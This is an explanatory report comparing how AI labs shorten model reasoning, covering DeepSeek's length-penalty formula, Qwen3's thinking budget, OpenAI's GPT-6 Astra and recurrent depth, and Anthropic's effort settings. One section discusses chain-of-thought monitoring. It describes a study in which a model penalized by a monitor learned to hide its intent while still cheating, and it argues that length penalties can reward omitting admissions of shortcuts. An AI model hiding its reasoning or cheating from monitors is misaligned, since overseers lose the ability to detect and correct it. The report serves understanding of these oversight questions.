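| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Reasoning added 62 points on HMMT but only 6 on software repairs, where the model can already check its work by running the code. Switching from High to Max made a difference mainly on Apex. The two modes differ in length penalty, context window and instruction, so these scores can't isolate the penalty's effect.

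DeepSeek says V4-Pro is more token-efficient than V3.2 on reasoning tasks such as Humanity's Last Exam. It supports this with a plot of score against tokens but gives no percentage. Its other documents disclose less. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) mentions an aim to balance reasoning with output length and lists the three modes, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek trained them or mention V4's length penalties.

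The headline efficiency figures for V4 concern computation per token. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation that V3.2 uses for each new token and 10% of the memory for stored context. V4-Flash uses 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory. The savings come from changes to attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text. V4 compresses that text and, in some layers, uses only the most relevant parts. V3.2 had already introduced a simpler version that selects 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. DeepSeek presents the savings as a way to make longer reasoning practical.

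DeepSeek updated V4-Flash on 31 July with new fine-tuning on the same architecture. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the model's score on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, rose from 40 to 50. DeepSeek didn't explain how the fine-tuning had changed.

### V4.1-Flash: a formula for effort

The next model came with much more detail. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and retired V4-Pro in its favour until a V4.1-Pro arrives, as reported in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek replaces the named modes with a number from 1 to 100, written into the system prompt as the requested reasoning effort. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each problem at each of a few effort levels, and the program adds this term to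 each response's reward:

length term = −min{ C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm }

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is the largest deduction allowed. The rate k(b) depends on the effort level b:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

At the lowest trained level, b_min, the rate is k₀. Each time the effort rises by τ, the rate falls to about 37% of its previous value.

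DeepSeek doesn't publish the constants, so the following ones are invented. Let the lowest level be 25, k₀ be 0.2, τ be 25, L_norm be 10,000 tokens and C_max be 0.4, and let a correct response earn 1 and a wrong one 0 before the deduction. Three of the eight attempts from the Moonshot examples would then score:

| Effort | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Correct, 14,000 tokens | Wrong, 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
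| 25 | 0.920 | 0.720 | −0.400 |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.897 | −0.177 |
| 75 | 0.989 | 0.962 | −0.065 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.986 | −0.024 |

The extra 10,000 tokens lower a correct response's score by 0.2 at effort 25 and by 0.01 at effort 100. The program compares each response only with others to the same problem at the same effort level.

The cap applies to the wrong response at effort 25, whose penalty would otherwise be 0.48. As long as C_max is below 1, a correct response scores higher than a wrong one regardless of length, as in Kimi k1.5 but not in K3. But once the penalty reaches the cap, additional tokens don't increase it.

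The formula also applies to wrong responses of any length. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards differ only because of length, so training favors the shortest wrong response. Toggle avoided this by suspending its budget on problems the model rarely solved. V4.1-Flash has no such exception, though the deduction at high effort is so small that this may not matter much.

DeepSeek explains the exponential with a simplified model. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving a problem after ℓ tokens of reasoning. The model does best to keep going until the next token adds exactly as much probability as it costs:

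p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L_norm

DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of another token fades exponentially, as a × exp(−ℓ / s), where a and s depend on the problem. Substituting this and solving for ℓ gives:

best length = constant + (s / τ) × (b − b_min)

The best length therefore increases linearly with the effort setting. If s were 5,000 tokens and τ were 25, each increase of 25 in effort would add 5,000 tokens. On a problem where further reasoning stays useful for longer, s is larger, so the same increase adds more tokens. This lets the model adjust its reasoning length to the problem without a separate token budget for each one. DeepSeek calls the linear relationship a local approximation and doesn't claim that measured lengths must follow it.

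Raising the effort from 25 to 100 multiplied output by roughly 2.5 and raised the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Scores rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Settings of 60 to 80 achieved most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens, while the last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement.

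The averages don't show how much results differ between benchmarks. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard problems, output grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The effort setting is also less dependable for agents than the main results suggest. When DeepSeek ran two coding benchmarks through three agent programs, output rose with every increase in effort, but accuracy sometimes plateaued or dipped at intermediate settings.

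These results show that the finished model responds to the number in its prompt. They don't isolate the effect of the length term, because DeepSeek didn't compare this model with one trained without that term, and the instruction may directly change the model's reasoning strategy. The final training stage, again on-policy distillation but now from more than 40 teachers, could also affect length. DeepSeek says that the post-training involved no new algorithms and that the substantive changes were in the data.

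Engineering choices unrelated to the reward can also shorten a model's responses by accident. DeepSeek's system starts training on each batch before all the responses are finished, and short responses finish first, so early batches contain too many of them. DeepSeek discards some of these so that the model doesn't learn to be too brief. It had already found a similar problem with interrupted responses in V4. Restarting them from the beginning would favor short ones, since a long response is more likely to be interrupted again, so its system saves each token and resumes where the response stopped.

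V4.1-Flash's effort labels mean different things depending on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own service offers low, high and max, which correspond to effort values of 50, 75 and 100. The open-source software uses 25 for low and 50 for high, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. "High" therefore requests less reasoning from a downloaded copy than from DeepSeek's service. The guide also repeats DeepSeek's statement that new weights released on 17 October scored higher on several benchmarks and produced shorter outputs, but it gives no figure or cause for the reduction.

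### Qwen3: two modes and a cut-off

Qwen's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes how to train a single model that can either reason before answering or answer directly. Qwen first taught the model to reason at length, by fine-tuning on long worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, a step it calls thinking mode fusion. A flag in the user's message sets whether the model reasons first. The examples without reasoning keep the tags that normally enclose it, but the tags are empty. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general tasks, including obeying the flags.

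Users can set a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches it, the software stops the model, inserts a sentence telling it that time is limited and that it must now answer from what it has so far, and closes the reasoning. The model then writes its answer. Qwen didn't train the model on interrupted reasoning. It attributes the ability to fusion, which had taught the model to answer after full reasoning and after none, and so apparently also after partial reasoning. Accuracy in mathematics, programming and science rose smoothly as the budget increased.

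Moonshot's budgets act during training, whereas Qwen's cuts off the model's reasoning at a limit without making it less wordy. If a model would find the key step after 12,000 tokens, a limit of 8,000 forces it to answer without that step, though a model trained to be brief might have reached it sooner. However, Qwen's thinking budget guarantees that the reasoning will not exceed the limit, while setting DeepSeek's effort to 25 only makes a short response likely.

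Qwen used distillation to avoid repeating the whole training process for its smaller models. It first trained each one on responses that a larger Qwen3 model had written in both modes, then used on-policy distillation from the larger model, the method V4 used a year later. Qwen also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on its 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same point. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours.

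DeepSeek had obtained a similar result with one of Qwen's earlier models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Both experiments concern training cost and the quality of small models, and neither shows that distillation reduces the number of tokens. A small model does less computation per token, but it is trained to reproduce its teacher's long reasoning along with its skill.

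In July 2025, Qwen dropped the combined design for its largest Qwen3 model and released separate versions for direct answers and for reasoning. It said the new reasoning version thinks for longer and recommended it for very complex problems.

### What each release disclosed

The table distinguishes a formula for the method from an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of the training to measure its effect.

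| Release | Method affecting length | Formula given? | Ablation given? | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None; length grew in training | – | – | None |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | None named | – | – | None; 12k tokens rose to 23k on AIME |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Training to compress the chain of thought | No | No | 20–50% fewer output tokens than R1-0528 at equal average performance |
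| DeepSeek V3.2 | Length penalty | No | Partial: Speciale had a weaker penalty but also different data | 28–56% fewer tokens than Speciale, with lower scores |
| DeepSeek V4 | Penalties and context windows set by mode; on-policy distillation | Distillation only | No | Better than V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam; no percentage |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Penalty that falls as requested effort rises | Yes, without the constants | No | About 60% fewer tokens at effort 25 than at 100, with scores 8 to 9 points lower |
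| V4.1-Flash, October update | Not stated | No | No | "Shorter outputs"; no amount |
| Qwen3, thinking budget | Cut-off during use, made possible by mode fusion | Procedure described | Accuracy at different budgets | Set by the user |
| Qwen3, small models | On-policy distillation | Procedure described | Yes, against reinforcement learning | About 90% fewer GPU-hours in training; no token saving |

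## OpenAI's statements, and the reported architecture of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that its models need fewer tokens but doesn't publish its method for achieving this. Its claims for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, mostly compare it with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days before the release, a news report said that Astra uses recurrent depth, an explanation for the lower token use that OpenAI had not offered. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra uses it.

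### What OpenAI claims for Astra

OpenAI's clearest claims about token use concern cybersecurity tasks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update from 1 September, it described Astra as significantly more token-efficient than Sol at finding software vulnerabilities and developing programs that exploit them. One test used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got the software to run code of its choosing far more often than Sol did, with far fewer output tokens. OpenAI gave the success rates two days later in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

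The table lists OpenAI's main efficiency claims for Astra, including one it quoted from a customer.

| Task | Compared with | Reported result | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for recent V8 flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0% success against 5.5%, with far fewer output tokens | Tokens, no figure |
| ExploitGym (exploits for known flaws) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% success against 30.3%, with substantially fewer output tokens | Tokens, no figure |
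| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 | Time |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | Sol as users then had it | 1.9 times as fast | Time, including a software update |
| A customer's creative workflows | Other models the customer tested | Up to 20% fewer tokens | Tokens |
| "Several evaluations" | Earlier models | Better results with substantially fewer output tokens, at a lower estimated cost per task | Tokens and cost, no figures |

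The only percentage for token savings comes from a customer, Higgsfield AI, which reported savings of up to 20% compared with other models it didn't name. Because 20% is the maximum, the average saving may have been much smaller.

OpenAI's most precise figure, 47% less time per task on OSWorld, comes from a simulation of waiting times. A model can finish sooner by writing less, but also by taking fewer actions or running on faster servers. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price, which shortens the wait without making the model more token-efficient. The Mind2Web figure combines Astra's speed with an update to Codex, the program through which the model operates the computer.

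In *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, OpenAI says that Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, although its price per token was higher. If Astra's input and output prices were both double an earlier model's, it would have to use fewer than half as many tokens, weighted by price, to cost less per task. Some of that reduction could be in input tokens, however, because an agent that takes fewer turns rereads its context fewer times.

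OpenAI also plotted benchmark scores against output tokens. Raschka reads the plots as showing that Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, but not necessarily fewer across all effort settings. Comparing at equal accuracy is more useful because the settings aren't equivalent between models. A user who moves from Sol to Astra may get the same result at a lower setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought were substantially shorter than Sol's when both ran at medium effort.

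### What OpenAI discloses about training

The system card's section on data and training has only a few general sentences. OpenAI writes that it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, and that they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The section has no reward formula, length limit or explanation of how the model learned to respond to different effort settings. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash, published the same month, includes a formula for how its model learned to respond to them.

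Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI compares versions of Astra from different points in training. It asked each for the same effort, but notes that the length of the reasoning may have changed during training. It doesn't say here whether reinforcement learning lengthened Astra's reasoning, as it did with DeepSeek's R1, or shortened it.

According to the developer guide, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, has five effort settings from low to max, with medium as the default. Some models in the family also accept "none", which turns reasoning off, but Astra doesn't. Developers can change the effort partway through a conversation without losing the discount for text the system has already processed, so they can raise it for a hard step and lower it for routine follow-ups.

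Settings like these suggest that OpenAI trained its models to produce outputs of different lengths on request. Moonshot and DeepSeek both did this by changing how length affected the reward. But DeepSeek also got longer reasoning in its Think Max mode partly by adding an instruction to the prompt, so a setting alone doesn't show how a model was trained.

OpenAI also writes in its guide that Astra tends to run broader tests than small coding tasks require, which wastes tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2 had a similar tendency. OpenAI offers developers a prompt that tells Astra to stop once the appropriate checks pass.

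### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI has said little about why Astra needs fewer tokens, and most of that is in discussions of safety. In the launch post, OpenAI says Astra's written reasoning has become less informative to anyone monitoring the model, partly because the model can solve problems in fewer written steps. This doesn't explain how the model came to need fewer steps.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to an explanation. He writes that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model that can work out 17 × 24 while producing a single token doesn't have to write out the partial products. Pachocki doesn't attribute any particular reduction in tokens to better pretraining,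 but it would account for the fewer written steps described in the launch post.

The system card contains some evidence that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics competition problems without letting them use one. It estimated how long a person would need for the problems that each model solves half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, a nearly ninefold increase. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI also found that the range of tasks Astra could do without a chain of thought had greatly expanded.

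This supports Pachocki's claim that models have become better without written reasoning, but not necessarily the claim that pretraining is the reason. Astra may also differ from Sol in its architecture and its reinforcement learning, and the institute's test measured the combined effect of all the differences.

A model can also save tokens by writing the same steps more tersely, for example by leaving out articles and connecting words. The institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. OpenAI would need to report the number of steps as well as the number of tokens to show how much of the saving comes from terser writing and how much from fewer steps.

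Output tokens include the answer as well as the reasoning. OpenAI says it trained Astra to include only relevant context in the documents and slides it produces. This is the launch post's clearest link between a training choice and shorter output, but it concerns finished work rather than reasoning.

Raschka's broader explanation is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and therefore backtrack less. As evidence, Raschka points to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. OpenAI may have trained the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it does show that token use can differ greatly within one generation of models, without a new architecture to explain it.

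This explanation fits Pachocki's view that new algorithms are largely discoveries made while scaling. Pachocki expects those with more computing power to find them. If that view is right, much of the token savings could be a by-product of improving the model in general. In the essay, Pachocki discusses a network's internals as something to understand and monitor, not as a way to shorten reasoning.

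### Whether a length penalty would break OpenAI's rule

In his essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI recognized early on that reading a model's chain of thought could help people check on it, and that the company has since tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process in training. This rule may restrict how OpenAI can shorten reasoning. Pachocki traces the company's reasoning models to an internal project called RLSlow, which in mid-2023 produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up this kind of training. He doesn't describe the algorithm, the reward or the model.

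Under this rule, training scores only the outcome of the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable and secondarily to prevent other developers from distilling it.

The concern has experimental support. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers penalized a model during training when a second model, acting as a monitor, detected cheating in its chain of thought. With too much of this training, the penalized model learned to hide its intent and still cheated at a significant rate. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chain of thought, even if that means giving up some performance.

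It isn't clear whether this rule covers a length penalty. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so two responses with the same answer and the same length get the same reward whatever their reasoning contains. In that sense, it doesn't supervise the content of the reasoning. For example, a 4,000-token chain that openly describes a plan to cheat scores no worse than one of equal length that conceals it.

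But length is a property of the process, so a reward that includes it no longer depends only on the outcome. Every passage that doesn't help the answer also lowers the reward slightly. With the invented constants used earlier for DeepSeek's formula, 10,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.2 at the lowest effort setting, so a 50-token remark lowers it by 0.001. Leaving out the remark avoids that reduction, whether the remark is a needless repetition or an admission that the model took a shortcut. The incentive is tiny for any one response, but training applies it across a very large number of them.

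In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra was under "no significant direct CoT grading pressures". "Grading" could mean that a model reads the chain of thought and scores its content, which would exclude a token count. It could also mean anything that makes the reward depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI's statements don't settle which meaning it uses, and neither the system card's statement nor Pachocki's account of the rule mentions length.

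OpenAI's response to breaches of the rule suggests the narrower reading. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes an incident in which models that scored responses during training could see the chains of thought. OpenAI treated this as a failure, found no clear harm to how informative the reasoning was, and said it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. The incident shows that the rule covers graders that can read the reasoning, but not that it permits grading by token count.

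Pachocki also says the boundary has become harder to maintain. A modern agent mixes its reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and with tool calls, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages and calls. A penalty on the total number of output tokens would apply to the reasoning, messages and tool calls alike. OpenAI could regard the penalty as supervising the agent's behaviour, even though it would also shorten the reasoning.

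Even the strictest version of the rule would leave OpenAI other ways to shorten responses. It could lower the maximum length, so that responses cut off before reaching an answer fail. It could distill from a model that already reasons briefly. It could also change the loss function, as Liu, Yin and colleagues did; in their work, responses grew longer with GRPO but shorter with GSPO. None of these methods requires interpretability or a separate reward term for length.

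### The report of recurrent depth and OpenAI's reply

The architectural explanation came from The Information, a technology news outlet. According to Reece's blog post *Astra* (2026), published on 2 September, the outlet reported on the evening of 1 September that Astra uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, so that more of its reasoning happens inside the network. The Information published another article about it on 2 September, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on the same day as the first report, doesn't mention looping.

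Pachocki replied on X. Reece's post quotes part of the reply, and Raschka quotes a longer version, in which Pachocki wrote that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also said that chains of thought were becoming a less reliable way to check on models, for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had called the reporting confused but hadn't denied that Astra uses recurrent depth.

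Depth here means the number of operations the network must perform one after another to produce a token. If GPT-4 passed each token through 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could use 50 to 200 layer passes per token. A total of 200 could come from 200 different layers, 100 layers run twice, or 50 layers run four times. Pachocki's statement therefore limits how much looping Astra could contain, but it doesn't show whether Astra loops at all.

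It also doesn't compare Astra with Sol, the model against which OpenAI measures its token savings. The statement would allow Astra to be up to twice as deep as Sol if Sol were as deep as GPT-4, and up to four times as deep if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the launch post, it credits years of research across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the main text doesn't mention looping or recurrent depth. The training section of the system card doesn't describe the architecture either. Later in the card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that "any architectural changes" don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. That wording doesn't establish whether the architecture changed.

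On the same day, Fortune reported Astra's recurrent depth as fact. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, writes that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra loops to some extent, but the reply that Raschka quotes doesn't contain that statement, and Kahn doesn't quote the researchers' words on it. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture.

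Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* three days later. The essay gives the reasons promised in the reply, including better pretraining and the mixing of reasoning with supervised communication, but it doesn't discuss Astra's architecture. Raschka, writing the week after the release, still found no official confirmation. OpenAI updated the system card on 9, 22 and 29 September. The listed changes include corrected benchmark results, revised safety sections and appendices on other products, but nothing about the architecture.

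OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, but the claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from news reports. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, because of The Information's reporting, the technique's good results in published research and Pachocki's remark about depth. Raschka acknowledges that the remark would also fit a model with a greater number of ordinary layers, and expects that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement.

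### What running the same layers twice saves

Raschka explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026. The model has 22 layers. It runs each token's internal representation through all 22, then runs the result through the same layers again before choosing the next token. Each token therefore gets 44 layers of computation, but the model stores only 22 sets of weights.

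About a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters are outside these layers, in the parts that convert text to numbers and back, which leaves about 2.25 billion in the layers. A conventional model with 44 different layers of the same size would have about 5.25 billion parameters in all, 2.25 billion more.

| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 3 billion | 3 billion | 5.25 billion |
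| Layer passes per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Sets of stored keys and values per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Looping therefore saves memory for weights, but not computation. Running the 22 layers twice takes about as much computation per token as running 44 different layers once. Training also takes more computation than it would with a single pass, because it has to calculate the weight updates through both passes.

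Looping doesn't save memory for earlier text either. As a model writes, it stores "keys" and "values" for each earlier token to avoid processing it again. A layer receives different inputs on its two passes, so it produces different keys and values each time, and the model has to keep both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes. This halved the storage but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate sets. They also tried a third pass, but didn't consider the small improvement worth the extra computation.

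Kahn, by contrast, writes that looping uses less computing power and that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% for the same performance. Such savings don't follow from the basic technique, which adds computation to every token, but some designs use fewer passes for easy tokens. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a design from 2025, a small trained component sets how many times each token goes through the repeated layers. Savings also depend on what the looped model is compared with, since it may match the performance of a larger conventional model.

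A more controlled comparison found a smaller gain. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study of models that run the middle half of their layers twice. The researchers adjusted the models' other dimensions so that the looped and conventional models had about the same computation per token, number of parameters and storage for earlier text. They estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. A saving in training computation doesn't show that the finished model writes fewer tokens.

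### Whether looping would explain shorter reasoning

Raschka suggests that a model that makes more passes may need fewer intermediate tokens, but adds that a larger conventional model would have the same advantage. Looping doesn't remove the chain of thought, since the model can still write out its reasoning.

Pachocki's limit on depth gives a rough idea of how much looping could contribute. A 10,000-token response from a model with 100 layers involves a million sequential layer passes. A model with 200 layer passes per token would reach a million in 5,000 tokens. If only the number of sequential operations mattered, doubling the depth could at best halve the number of tokens, and the total computation would stay about the same. But a written token also records an intermediate result that every later step can use, and extra depth doesn't fully replace that.

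Published experiments suggest that the benefit of looping depends on the task. Raschka describes a 2025 study of a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose operator can choose how many loops it runs for each token. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, largely levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on grade-school mathematics and programming problems kept improving with more. Another 2025 study found that looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. Models write long chains of thought for multi-step problems, so looping could plausibly replace some of that writing.

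Only one experiment Raschka cites measured the length of the reasoning, and its result was less encouraging. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 paper, tested a related design that passes the network's final internal state for one token on to the next, rather than repeating layers for the same token. In a base model with a billion parameters, the design shortened the reasoning on MATH500 while accuracy held or improved, but this effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning as much. OpenAI could test this for Astra by training two versions that differ only in looping and comparing their token use at equal accuracy.

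## Anthropic's and Google's statements

Anthropic and Google also sell closed models, and some of their token figures are more exact than OpenAI's figures for Astra. For its best-known figure, Anthropic names the benchmark, the older model and the effort setting. It has also outlined how a Claude model learns to respond to an effort setting, though in far less detail than Moonshot and DeepSeek gave.

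### What Anthropic measured on Opus 4.5

Anthropic introduced its effort setting with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and used 48% fewer output tokens.

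The saving in money was smaller, because Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5's output tokens and their cost are both set at 100, the comparison looks like this:

| | Sonnet 4.5, best score | Opus 4.5, medium effort | Opus 4.5, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 100 | 24 | 52 |
| Cost of output tokens | 100 | 40 | 87 |
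| Score | Baseline | Same | 4.3 points higher |

The table leaves out input tokens, which can make up much of an agent's bill.

Comparing the models at an equal score is fair in principle, but using Sonnet 4.5's best score probably favors Opus 4.5, because a model often uses tokens least efficiently at its best score. If Sonnet 4.5 needed a large share of its tokens to gain the last point or two, the saving at a slightly lower score would be less than 76%.

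The comparison is also between different product lines. Opus is Anthropic's more capable and more expensive line, so Opus 4.5 may have needed fewer tokens because it is a bigger model, rather than because Anthropic had found a way to train for brevity. A comparison with the previous Opus would have avoided this problem, but Anthropic says only that Opus 4.5 uses "dramatically fewer tokens than its predecessors".

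Anthropic says smarter models solve problems in fewer steps, with less backtracking, less redundant exploration and less verbose reasoning. Raschka explained OpenAI's savings in much the same way. Anthropic's explanation covers which parts of the output shrank, but not what the company did in training to shrink them.

The launch post also quotes customers. One, writing about GitHub Copilot, reported that the model used half as many tokens, and another reported that it passed more tests with up to 65% fewer tokens. A third, which tested the model in Junie, a coding agent, said the model used fewer tokens because it took fewer steps. Anthropic selected these statements, and they don't give enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

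### Tokens, prices and speed in 2026

Anthropic's two later claims are harder to turn into token counts, and neither came with a percentage. In July 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 gave better results than Opus 4.7 for about the same number of tokens, with both at their default effort. It also said that Claude Fable 5, released in June, often did better at lower effort settings than earlier models did at "xhigh", the second-highest setting.

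Anthropic also made its models cheaper without shortening their output. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* reports that the August release kept standard token prices the same but cut the price of cache reads by 75%. A cache read is input that the provider has already processed and stored. If an agent reread 100,000 stored tokens on each of 50 turns, those reads would cost $1.25 at the new price instead of $5, with no change in the amount the agent writes.

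The headline figures in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) are for speed and price. The models generate output up to 30% faster than their predecessors, and output costs $40 per million tokens instead of $50. A 20,000-token response would cost $0.80 instead of $1.00. If the old model wrote 50 tokens per second (an invented speed), the response could take about five minutes instead of nearly seven. The user would save time and money even though the model wrote the same number of tokens.

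The system card for these models says more about token use, because it gives the average cost of a task at different effort settings. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the figures for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project:

| Model and effort | Average cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $6.72 | Nearly the same as Opus 5.5 at max |
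| Fable 5.2, max | $44.70 | Below Fable 5.2 at xhigh |
| Opus 5.5, max | $12.82 | Nearly the same as Fable 5.2 at high |

Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5, except for cache reads, which cost the same. If Anthropic calculated both costs at standard rates, Fable 5.2's usage at high effort would have cost $3.36 to $6.72 at Opus 5.5's prices, depending on how much of it was cache reads, which is 48% to 74% less than Opus 5.5's $12.82. As with Opus 4.5, though, this compares one model at a moderate setting with another at its least efficient setting.

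The two Fable 5.2 figures are for the same model at the same prices, so the difference comes from how many tokens it read and wrote. A task cost 6.7 times as much at max effort as at high, and the score at max was lower than at xhigh. Nohara and colleagues found a similar peak in small models.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, Claude Opus 5 costs less per task than Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, but more than most other models.

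### How Claude's effort setting works

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) gives Anthropic's fullest explanation of the setting. Hallie works on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which sends the effort level to the model with the user's prompt. Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level, and the weights that store this behaviour don't change during use. The level sets how thorough and how certain the model has to be before it treats a task as done.

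Effort therefore affects Claude's actions as well as the length of its chain of thought. At higher levels, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and does more of a long task before returning to the user. At lower levels, it is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it. In Hallie's illustration, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low.

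The model can still stop early at a high effort setting. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan that lists three possible causes. If the first check finds the bug, Claude will typically write that the other two checks are no longer needed and skip them. Hallie also says that Claude generally doesn't pad simple tasks at high effort, and that Anthropic's team "pays close attention to 'overthinking' during model training" because overthinking makes the model less effective.

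That remark is the closest the article comes to describing how Anthropic controls length in training, and it could refer to several practices. Staff might watch a graph of response lengths and stop a run that goes wrong, remove long-winded examples from the training data, or add a length penalty to the reward. In its teaching material for users, Anthropic describes the problem more concretely, saying that a model at too high a setting may reach the right answer, keep checking it and then abandon it.

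Hallie doesn't give the reward, the training data or an ablation. Without the reward and data, readers can't tell whether Anthropic penalizes tokens more heavily at low effort, as DeepSeek does for V4.1-Flash, or whether Claude learned the effort levels from examples of different lengths, much as Qwen3 learned its two modes. Only an ablation would show how much any of these methods reduced token use. Anthropic's other documents for the same generation don't seem to give these details either, since *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the models' architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

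Anthropic's developer documentation, *Effort*, calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a hard problem can still take many tokens at a low setting. At the max setting, the model pursues capability however many tokens that takes. A length penalty that fell to almost nothing at the top setting, as DeepSeek's does, would produce this behaviour, but so could training on long examples.

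The documentation says that effort affects all output tokens, including replies and tool calls. But it also says that effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, and it advises users to ask for shorter ones in the prompt. A penalty on total output would normally shorten replies too. This suggests that Fable 5.2's training either penalised mainly reasoning and tool calls or included another reward that kept replies from getting shorter, though this is a guess based on the model's behaviour.

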